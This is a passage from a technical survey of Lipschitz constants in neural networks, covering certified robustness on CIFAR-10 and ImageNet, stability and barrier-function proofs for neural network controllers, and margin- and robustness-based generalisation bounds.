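Verifiers mostly work with the ℓ∞ norm, which makes their results hard to compare with ℓ2 certificates. The BRONet paper lists several CIFAR-10 networks designed for ℓ∞ verification. The best, STAPS, has an accuracy of 79.8% and a certified accuracy of 62.7% when every pixel value may change by up to 2 brightness levels.

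Converting BRONet's ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞ allows a rough comparison with ℓ∞ certificates. Dividing 108 by √3,072 gives 1.95, so an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers a change of up to 1.95 levels in every value. Trained without extra images, BRONet has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at that radius, about 20 points less than STAPS at almost the same ℓ∞ radius. For changes of up to 8 levels, an attack reduces BRONet's accuracy to 21.0%, while the best networks in the list have a certified accuracy of 35.3%. A tighter certificate for BRONet couldn't close that gap, because certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack. However, BRONet's ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers a change of 36 levels in a single value, which an ℓ∞ certificate for 2 levels doesn't.

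Specialised ℓ∞ training is therefore the better choice when an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Lipschitz networks suit attacks in which the total change is limited, especially when certificates have to be computed as quickly as predictions.

### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can, in one sense, represent the functions that accurate classification needs, although critics object that it cannot. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same predictions. For two classes, a 1-Lipschitz score can certify the largest possible radius at every input, because the distance to the decision boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other, is itself 1-Lipschitz.

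If two inputs from different classes are a distance d apart, no classifier, whatever its architecture, can classify both correctly with both certified radii above d/2.

The objection is stronger for particular architectures. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both weight matrices have norm √2. If each norm is limited to 1, this network can produce only |x|/2. Limiting each layer's norm is stricter than limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole function, because when one neuron is off, its share of the signal is lost.

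Changing the activation solves this problem. MaxMin applied to (x, −x)/√2 gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of (1, −1)/√2 turn this into |x|, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 at every step. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with GroupSort, the general form of MaxMin, can approximate every Lipschitz function without exceeding its constant, although their proof constrains the weights in the ℓ∞ norm. ReLU also works in a residual layer, since x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Murari and colleagues showed in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region. Both results cover functions with a single output, and the case of several outputs is open.

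*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* questions whether special layers are necessary. It trains networks directly against the product bound and replaces ReLU with pairs of sines and cosines. These pairs never shut off a signal completely, because the squared slopes of sin(t) and cos(t) add up to 1. At most of the Lipschitz limits tested, these networks had a lower classification loss than networks built from Sandwich, AOL or SLL layers.

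These theorems concern networks of unlimited size, and real networks still lose accuracy. The BRONet paper attributes the small gaps of real networks to limited capacity, and LipNeXt's scaling tests partly support this. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth of a 2,048-channel network from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy.

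A shortage of training data also seems to limit certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points, a sign of overfitting. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, four such gains would require 16 times as many images.

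## What does a bound guarantee for a neural network controller?

A controller's output, unlike a classifier's, affects its next input, so a small error can grow as it travels around the feedback loop. A Lipschitz bound is sometimes enough to prove that the error dies out.

A feedback loop consists of a plant, which is the system under control, and a controller that reads the plant's state and sends back a command. Take the plant

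x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

with the command u(t) = 0.45·f(x(t)), where f is the small tanh network. Suppose two copies of this loop start from different states. If their states differ by Δx, then one step later they differ by at most (0.5 + 0.45L)|Δx|. The copies therefore converge towards each other whenever 0.5 + 0.45L is below 1.

| Value used for L | L | 0.5 + 0.45L | Proves convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
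| True constant | 0.9335 | 0.92 | Yes |
| LipSDP | 1 | 0.95 | Yes |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 1.14 | No |
| Product bound | 2 | 1.40 | No |

The loop is the same in every row, and all its trajectories converge to the state x ≈ 0.673. A looser bound gives a smaller certified radius, but for this loop any bound above 1.11 gives no guarantee.

### The small-gain argument

The same reasoning works for plants with many states. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squares over all time steps, and the gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify that size. The incremental gain, used here, is the largest factor by which the system can magnify the difference between two signals.

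For two runs that start from the same state, the plant equation gives ‖Δx‖ ≤ 0.5‖Δx‖ + ‖Δu‖, so the plant's gain is at most 2. The controller's gain is at most 0.45L. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the product of the two gains is below 1. Here the product is at most 0.9L, which gives the same limit on L as before. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) proves a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

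The argument also limits the effect of disturbances. If a disturbance d adds to the command, then ‖Δx‖ ≤ 0.9L‖Δx‖ + 2‖Δd‖, so the loop magnifies disturbances by at most

2/(1 − 0.9L).

The guarantee is 12.5 with the true constant and 20 with LipSDP's bound. That bound is 7% above the true L, but it makes the guarantee 60% larger because the denominator is close to zero.

Engineers can also use the condition to choose the other parts of the loop. *Neural-ESO* (2026) combines a network with a conventional controller and an observer, which estimates quantities that the sensors don't measure. Its small-gain inequalities show that a network with a smaller Lipschitz constant needs less stabilising gain from the controller and observer. The inequalities guarantee that the errors eventually stay within a bounded region, but not that the errors vanish.

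### What a single number leaves out

A Lipschitz bound limits the size of the controller's response but not its sign. Suppose the command in the example is u = −1.2·tanh(x), which pushes the state back towards zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.2, so the small-gain test fails because 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 is greater than 1. But the slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so the slope of the whole loop is between 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and 0.5, and any two trajectories converge. With u = +1.2·tanh(x), the loop pushes states near zero away from it, but the Lipschitz constant is the same, so no test that uses only L can distinguish the two controllers.

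A semidefinite program can keep the sign by combining LipSDP's inequalities with a Lyapunov function, which is a positive quantity that decreases at every step. Try V = Δx² and write Δh for the change in tanh(x). The inequality for the neuron is Δh(Δx − Δh) ≥ 0. With a multiplier of 1, the condition to check is that

(0.5Δx − 1.2Δh)² − Δx² + 2Δh(Δx − Δh)

is negative for all Δx and Δh that are not both zero. It equals −0.75Δx² + 0.8ΔxΔh − 0.56Δh², which is negative because 0.8² is less than 4 · 0.75 · 0.56. For larger systems, V becomes ΔxᵀPΔx, and the solver looks for the matrix P and the multipliers together. The constraint matrix then has a row for every plant state and every hidden neuron, so the program becomes expensive for deep networks in the same way as LipSDP.

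One advantage of ignoring the sign is that the small-gain proof for the original loop still holds if the command arrives one or even ten steps late, because a delay doesn't magnify a signal. With the controller −1.2·tanh(x), by contrast, a one-step delay makes small deviations from zero grow by about 10% per step on average.

In an early method that keeps some of this information, Jin and Lavaei (2018, *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*) set separate lower and upper limits on the partial derivative of each controller output with respect to each input. For −1.2·tanh(x) these limits would be −1.2 and 0, which preserves the sign. Setting both limits to zero can record that one part of a decentralised controller doesn't receive another part's measurements. A semidefinite program then checks whether every controller within the limits keeps the loop's gain finite. The controller may change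 while it learns, as long as it stays within the limits. Jin and Lavaei tested the method on aircraft flying in formation and on frequency control in a power grid.

The theorem requires the linear part of the plant to be stable without the network. The small-gain argument has the same restriction, since an unstable plant has infinite gain. A common solution is to stabilise the plant with a simple linear controller first and let the network add a correction.

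### Stability around one equilibrium

Comparing all pairs of trajectories can be stricter than necessary. If the network's command in the example is 0.6·f(x) instead of 0.45·f(x), the test requires L < 0.83. No valid Lipschitz bound can satisfy this, because the true constant is 0.9335. Two trajectories near x = −1.06 do move apart briefly, by up to 6% per step.

Yet every trajectory converges to an equilibrium at x ≈ 0.787. Proving this only requires comparing each state with the equilibrium. A chord of tanh that starts at the first neuron's equilibrium value has a slope between 0 and 0.623, so that neuron adds at most 0.6 · 0.623 to the loop's factor. The second neuron lowers the factor by between 0 and 0.6. Each step therefore shrinks the distance to the equilibrium to at most 0.5 + 0.374 ≈ 0.87 of its previous value.

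Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, turn this idea into a semidefinite program that also works when stability holds only near the equilibrium:

1. Choose an interval around the equilibrium value of each input to the first hidden layer.
2. Propagate these intervals through the network and compute the range of chord slopes for every neuron.
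3. Search for a Lyapunov function that decreases for all slopes in these ranges, and for which the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 lies inside the region where the chosen intervals hold.

Since V decreases, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, so the slope ranges remain valid. Every trajectory from inside the ellipsoid converges to the equilibrium.

The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) is unstable on its own, but the controller u = −0.8·tanh(x) stabilises it near zero. For |x| ≤ 3, the ratio tanh(x)/x is at least 0.33, so each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.4 and 0.94. Above x ≈ 4, tanh has levelled off and the control input is too small to offset the plant's growth. The state then grows without limit, so no Lipschitz bound, however accurate, can prove global stability.

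Yin and colleagues applied their method to an inverted pendulum and to the steering of a vehicle with an uncertain actuator. The method requires a known equilibrium, but a constant disturbance or a change in the plant can move the equilibrium. An incremental proof doesn't depend on where the equilibrium is.

### Combining a fast bound with the plant

In their 2026 paper on feedback loops, Wang and colleagues look for a compromise between the small-gain test and the full semidefinite program. Write Δx for the change in the network's input and Δw for the change in its output. Their method describes the network by an inequality of the form

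ΔxᵀY₁Δx + 2ΔxᵀY₃Δw + ΔwᵀY₂Δw ≤ 0.

A Lipschitz bound is the special case Y₁ = −L²I, Y₂ = I and Y₃ = 0. The cross term, set by Y₃, can capture whether the output rises or falls with the input. For −1.2·tanh(x), a valid inequality is Δw² + 1.2ΔxΔw ≤ 0, which holds only if the output moves in the opposite direction to the input. Y₁ can weight each input separately, so a plant state that barely affects the network's output gets a small weight.

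Wang and colleagues prove that the full program splits exactly into one constraint for the plant and one for the network, linked only by Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. To avoid solving the large network constraint directly, they fix Y₁ and use a fast Lipschitz method, such as ECLipsE or LipDiff, to choose the multipliers for all layers except the last. A small program then finds Y₂, Y₃ and the Lyapunov function, and another improves Y₁. These steps repeat for up to ten rounds. The size of the small programs depends on the plant and the last two layers, but not on the network's depth. If the method finds no proof, the result is "unknown", because a different choice of multipliers might have worked.

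The tests measure how much the loop can magnify the difference between two disturbances. The plants have one or five states, and the networks have 50 neurons per layer. Each plant also contains an uncertain component, and the proof assumes only that this component satisfies a few inequalities. The table shows the guaranteed limits on the magnification, so lower is better.

| Method | 1 state, 60 layers | 1 state, 100 layers | 5 states, 60 layers | 5 states, 100 layers | Docking |
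|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 6.41 | Out of memory | 7.68 | Out of memory | 1.15 |
| Combined method with LipDiff | 6.46 | 6.49 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 1.23 |
| Combined method with ECLipsE | 6.55 | 6.74 | 7.90 | 8.18 | 1.38 |
| Small gain with LipDiff | 7.14 | 7.35 | 9.20 | 9.72 | 1.79 |
| Small gain with ECLipsE | 7.39 | 7.67 | 10.58 | 10.81 | 1.96 |

The combined method with ECLipsE gives better limits than the small-gain test with LipDiff, even though LipDiff's Lipschitz bounds are tighter here. For these loops, keeping the link between plant and network matters more than tightening the Lipschitz bound. Chordal decomposition gave the same limits as the full program, but it too ran out of memory at 80 layers on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. At 5,000 layers, the combined method with a closed-form bound still lowered the five-state plant's limit from 10.29 to 7.72.

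The docking test is closer to an application. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another under a standard linear controller, and a network with two layers of 256 neurons and two outputs adds a correction to the thrust. The actual thrust may differ from the command by 5% on each axis. The state combines positions in metres with velocities in metres per second, so the limit of 1.15 depends on the choice of units and is mainly useful for comparing methods.

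### Safety from a finite set of samples

A stable loop can still pass through a dangerous state on its way to the equilibrium. A barrier function h, which is non-negative on a set of safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, helps to rule this out. The proof must show that a safe state always leads to another safe state.

In the original loop, with u = 0.45·f(x), call a state safe if f(x) ≥ 0, which means that x lies between −1.53 and 1.53. The network f is then its own barrier function. We have to prove that

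q(x) = f(0.5x + 0.45f(x))

is non-negative for every safe x. Software can check only finitely many points, but the Lipschitz constant of q is at most L(0.5 + 0.45L), which limits how far q can fall between them.

With LipSDP's bound, the Lipschitz constant for q is 0.95, and two samples are enough to show that q is positive at every safe state. q is 0.738 at x = 0.766 and 1.02 at x = −0.766. Every safe state is within 0.767 of one of these points, so q can fall by at most 0.729 from its value there and remains positive. With the product bound, the constant is 2.8 because L enters its formula twice, and an evenly spaced grid needs seven points.

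If a function h with Lipschitz constant L is at least γ at every sample, and every point is within ε of a sample, then h is non-negative everywhere as long as Lε ≤ γ. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses this argument with the signs reversed to prove that a learned barrier function is negative throughout a region labelled unsafe. The proof needs only a local Lipschitz constant around each sample, so the samples can be further apart where the function changes slowly.

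The number of samples grows quickly with the number of plant states. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the grid spacing for n states as 2ε/√n. For a four-dimensional box with sides of length 2 and ε = 0.1, the spacing is 0.1 and the grid has 20⁴ = 160,000 points. Halving the Lipschitz bound L allows ε to double, which reduces the grid to 10⁴ = 10,000 points. In general, halving L reduces the grid by a factor of about 2ⁿ, or about 4,000 for twelve states, but the smaller grid can still be far too large to check.

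Random sampling doesn't remove this dependence. In *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), the required number of samples depends on (ε/L)ⁿ, where ε is now a tolerance, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) instead divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and bounds the error within each one. It needs dense samples only where the safety condition is close to failing.

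A network can also serve as the Lyapunov function. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) builds one from layers with a fixed Lipschitz bound and subtracts its value at the origin, so that it is zero there. If the function has Lipschitz bound L, a disturbance that moves the next state by δ raises its value by at most Lδ. A small L is useful only if, without the disturbance, the function still decreases by more than Lδ at each step. Multiplying the function by 0.1 doesn't help, because it reduces the decrease and Lδ by the same factor.

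### Training a controller to meet the limit

Training can keep the bound L at or below the limit L₀ set by the plant. If a network with n weight matrices exceeds this limit, Jin and Lavaei multiply every weight matrix by (L₀/L)^(1/n), which lowers a product bound to exactly L₀.

A loose bound can make this rule shrink the weights unnecessarily. In the original example, the limit is about 1.1 and the small network's product bound is 2, so the rule would multiply both weight matrices by 0.74, although the loop is already stable. With LipSDP's bound of 1, no change is necessary.

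In a 2025 paper, ul Abdeen and colleagues build LipSDP's constraint into training. Their method, Lip-Loop, rewrites each activation so that its slopes lie between −1 and 1 instead of between α and β. After a change of variables, the constraint is jointly convex in the transformed weights and the multipliers, so the multipliers no longer have to stay fixed while the weights change. The overall training problem is still non-convex, and like the method of Pauli and colleagues, Lip-Loop alternates between two sets of weights. The two sets match only to within a tolerance, so recomputing the bound for the final weights is safest.

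On handwritten digits, Lip-Loop reached 97.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 9.8, compared with 96.5% and 140.6 for ordinary training and 96.3% and 13.2 for the earlier method of Pauli and colleagues. A controller with a bound of 9.8 would pass the small-gain test if the plant's gain were below 0.102, while a bound of 140.6 would require a plant gain below 0.007. But all the experiments concern classification, so they do not show how well a controller would perform with its Lipschitz bound limited in this way.

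For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose RS-LMI, which relies on the product bound and saves time by testing each weight matrix only on a random subspace. They state that the bound holds with high probability, but this is doubtful for the constraint as they write it. If a matrix stretches only one of 100 input directions, a random subspace of dimension 10 will usually show only about a third of the true stretch. A stability proof should therefore use spectral norms computed from the full matrices after training.

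### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on a model of the plant. In the original loop with LipSDP's bound, if the plant's coefficient is 0.56 instead of 0.5, the sum is 1.01 and the proof fails, although the loop still converges. An engineer who knows that the coefficient is between 0.45 and 0.54 can run the test with 0.54, and the result covers the whole range. Wang and colleagues similarly handle the uncertain thrust in their docking example by requiring the proof to hold for every error of up to 5%, so the guarantee does not cover larger errors.

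The guarantee also requires a known limit on disturbances. If a disturbance of at most 0.01 enters the original loop at every step, LipSDP's bound guarantees that the state eventually stays within 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 of the equilibrium. A proof that uses a local Lipschitz bound, such as Xu and Sivaranjani's, must also show that no allowed disturbance can push the state out of the region where the bound holds.

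If the plant changes over time, trajectories can approach one another without converging to a fixed point. Wang and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = (0.5 + β)x(t) + b, where β alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. For b = 1, every trajectory ends up switching between about 2.76 and 2.93. Their conditions still guarantee that trajectories stay bounded if the inequalities for the uncertain component hold in a slightly stronger form.

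Even when a loop settles, the Lipschitz bound does not determine the equilibrium. Changing the small network's output bias moves the equilibrium away from 0.673 but leaves L unchanged, so the same certificate would apply to a controller that steers the plant to the wrong equilibrium.

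## Does a small Lipschitz constant explain generalisation?

A network generalises well if its error rate on new data is close to its error rate on the training data. The generalisation gap is the first rate minus the second, so a classifier with no training errors and a test error of 20% has a gap of 20 percentage points.

In their survey, Luo and colleagues write that Lipschitz continuity governs generalisation as well as robustness. The intuition is that a function with a small Lipschitz constant should produce similar outputs for a new image and the training images closest to it. This helps only if those training images are close enough to the new image and belong to the same class as it.

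### A bound from margins and weight norms

The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2 if the first class is correct and −2 if the second is.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound on test error that combines the margins with the sizes of the weights. Choose any margin γ > 0. With high probability over n independent training examples, the test error is at most

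(share of training examples with a margin of at most γ) + BR/(γ√n),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors and a small term for unlucky samples. B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. R is the spectral complexity,

R = ‖Wₘ‖₂⋯‖W₀‖₂ · (r₀^(2/3) + ⋯ + rₘ^(2/3))^(3/2),

where rₖ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wₖ, divided by ‖Wₖ‖₂. This form assumes that the network has no biases and that its activations have slopes of at most 1 and are zero at zero.

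A larger γ shrinks the second term but counts more training examples in the first. Quadrupling the size of the training set halves the second term. The first factor of R is the product bound. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that dividing this bound by γ is essential, because scaling up the last weight matrix increases the margins and the product bound by the same factor.

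The ratio rₖ measures how widely layer k spreads its weights over its neurons. It is 1 if only one row of Wₖ is non-zero, and 100 if Wₖ is an orthogonal 100 × 100 matrix. For residual networks, one can subtract the identity from each matrix before adding up the row lengths, so that the sum measures only departures from the identity.

These ratios can make the bound on test error useless even when the product bound is as small as possible. A network with ten orthogonal 100 × 100 weight matrices has a product bound of 1, but R is about 3,160. With 60,000 training inputs of length 1, the second term is 12.9/γ. No margin in this network can exceed √2, so the bound on test error is above 900%, even without the logarithmic factors. Bartlett and colleagues use this bound to compare networks, not to predict error rates.

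### Why LipSDP cannot replace the product

Bartlett and colleagues call the product of the spectral norms the Lipschitz constant, but their proof would not hold with LipSDP's tighter value in place of the product. The proof replaces the infinite set of possible weight matrices with a finite list of approximations and counts them. An approximation error in one layer is multiplied by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. The product therefore limits how far the output moves when the weights change, whereas LipSDP's value limits how far it moves when the input changes and the weights stay fixed.

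For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but changing the first output weight from 1 to 1.1 raises the constant to 0.1. The proof has to count such neighbouring functions too.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the product is unavoidable for the set of all ReLU networks with a product bound of at most r. The Rademacher complexity of this set, which measures how well its functions can match random signs at the training inputs, grows at least in proportion to r. They prove no matching result for the ratios, so a better proof might reduce those.

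Part of LipSDP's advantage carries over to the generalisation bound, because a user can rescale the ReLU neurons before applying the theorem. The theorem covers all weight matrices at once, and this rescaling changes neither the function nor its test error. For the network (ReLU(10x₁)/10, ReLU(x₂)), removing the factors of 10 lowers the product bound from 10 to 1. R falls by a smaller factor, from 31.1 to 5.7, because the ratios in it rise.

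### Knowing only the Lipschitz constant

Another kind of bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole function instead of the weights. It must hold for every function with that constant, and in high dimensions there are too many such functions for the bound to be useful.

Any two corners of a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are at least 1 apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant 2 can assign them the labels 1 and −1 in any pattern. For d = 16 there are 65,536 corners, and even if the labels of 10,000 are known, the function can give the rest any labels. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the labels can still follow any pattern on a set of 2,048 corners that are at least 2 apart. A cube with one dimension for each of the 784 pixels in a small image has about 10²³⁶ corners.

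In general, bringing the generalisation gap below ε for all functions with Lipschitz constant L takes roughly (L/ε)ᵈ samples. Real images fill only a small part of the cube, so their effective dimension is lower, but a guarantee that relied on this would depend on how the images are distributed as well as on L.

Some textbooks explain why large networks generalise by using the set of all functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes small networks by their parameters, but treats very large networks with small weights as a subset of this set, whose size does not depend on the number of parameters. This explains why adding parameters need not increase the generalisation gap, but it does not explain why the gap is small with a realistic number of images, because of the exponential dependence on dimension.

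### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reverse the question and ask how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The network has p parameters of moderate size, and small changes in them change the function only slightly. Without a size limit, one huge parameter could select any function from an enormous list.
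- The labels contain noise with variance σ² > 0. Without noise, a small and smooth network might fit the data perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant on most of them. The chance that it differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. For d = 784, c = 1, L = 1 and t = 0.2, this is about 3 in 10 million.

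Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. If the network's mean squared training error is below σ² by at least ε, then with high probability

L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A network with a moderate Lipschitz constant therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas n are usually enough for merely fitting n labels.

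The proof is simplest for random labels of 1 and −1. To fit them, a fixed function has to be near 1 on about half the inputs and near −1 on the others. By isoperimetry, the function stays close to its mean, so it comes near at least one of these values with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²) per input. The chance that it fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). Since p parameters give roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most about eᵖ times as large, so a fit is unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

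For 60,000 digit images with 784 pixels each, the rule of thumb √(nd/p) gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of 28 for a network with 60,000 parameters and about 1 for one with 47 million. The proved lower bound is much weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original theorem with a factor of ε/512, where ε is at most 1, so with c = 1 the proved bound for 60,000 parameters is at most 0.055. The theorem is therefore good evidence for how the bound scales with n, d and p, but not for its value in a particular network.

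Bubeck and Sellke apply the rule to ImageNet in a discussion they call highly speculative. They estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than robustly trained networks had at the time. They assume that the images' effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for that dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached.

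### What the law implies about test error

Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't guarantee a low test error. In an example from Bubeck and Sellke, the training inputs are random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere, and the function is a sum of bumps, one centred on each input, with a radius of 1 and a height equal to that input's label. This function fits every label, needs about nd parameters and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. But a new random input is about 1.41 away from every training input, so the function returns 0 there whatever the training labels were, and it fails to generalise despite its small Lipschitz constant.

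The same proof also gives a generalisation bound. Under isoperimetry, the gap for functions with Lipschitz constant L and p parameters is at most of order

L·√(p/(nd)),

plus terms that shrink like 1/√n. This L belongs to the whole function, so a LipSDP bound can take its place. Counting parameters alone gives √(p/n), so smoothness improves the bound when L is below √d.

But the bound is small only when p is well below nd/L², and in that range the law rules out fitting noisy labels. The bound therefore can't explain why a network that has fitted the noise in its training data still performs well on new data. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between fitting, robustness and generalisation as an open problem. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other input distributions, but a limit on L for networks that fit their training data still gives no direct information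 about test error.

### Measurements

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They tracked the generalisation gap and the product of the spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Both were larger for random labels.

Random labels can explain both the larger Lipschitz constant and the larger gap, so this correlation does not show that a large constant causes a large gap. With random labels for ten classes, every classifier has a test error of about 90%, whatever its Lipschitz constant. Random labels also force the network to separate similar images, which makes the function steeper.

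During training, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margins removed the growth, as expected from the theorem. The margins, normalised by R and the size of the inputs, also ordered the datasets plausibly. They were much larger for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10. Margins for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. A penalty on the squared weights had no visible effect on the margins. These results appear as plots, with the Lipschitz curves rescaled to make their shapes comparable, so they don't show how much the gap changes with a given change in the product.

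Other experiments varied the size of the network. As networks grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the smallest size that can fit all the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) estimated the Lipschitz constants of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and residual networks on CIFAR-10. Both an upper bound and a lower estimate from gradients at data points peaked near the same network size as the test error. The lower estimate behaved similarly on validation images and random inputs.

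Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, also found double descent in both kinds of estimate. Because both estimates peak at the same point, the true constant probably does too.

A common cause is again possible. In the first of these studies, the distance between the trained weights and their initial values followed the same double descent, and the study attributes the pattern mainly to the curvature of the training loss as a function of the weights. If that explanation is right, the Lipschitz constant and the test error both depend on which solution training finds.

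Rescaling neurons can change the product bound without changing the function the network computes, which further weakens the bound as an explanation of generalisation. A fall in the bound during training may therefore come from rescaled weights rather than from a change in the predictions.

### Changing the constant deliberately

Setting the Lipschitz limit in advance is a more direct test of cause and effect. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* trained digit classifiers with layers of 100 neurons under ten limits from 10 to 100, each applied to a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The table shows the training loss for four of the six methods. The last two columns are for networks trained directly against the product bound.

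| Lipschitz limit | Sandwich | SLL | Product bound, ReLU | Product bound, sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Raising the limit on the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 100 lowered the training loss of the sine and cosine network by a factor of about 65,000. But test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and every limit, a range of 74 images out of 10,000, so a tenfold change in the limit had little effect on generalisation. This evidence is limited because handwritten digits are easy to classify and the labels contained no added noise, which left little overfitting for a smaller constant to prevent. The study was also designed mainly to achieve a low training loss under a given limit, not a small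 generalisation gap.

Its second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Each had a Lipschitz bound of at most 1, measured in a norm learned separately for that network. With 16 numbers per image, the mean squared test error per pixel ranged from 0.0222 for the sine and cosine network to 0.0301 for Sandwich. Test error was slightly below training error for every method, so the differences in test error came from how well each network could fit images in general, not from a generalisation gap.

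On harder images, networks with a strict Lipschitz limit usually have lower ordinary accuracy than unconstrained ones, which suggests that a small constant is not enough to produce good generalisation. A moderate limit could still help where a network would otherwise fit noisy labels, since the law of robustness shows that a small enough constant prevents this. But the same limit can prevent the network from learning real distinctions between similar images.
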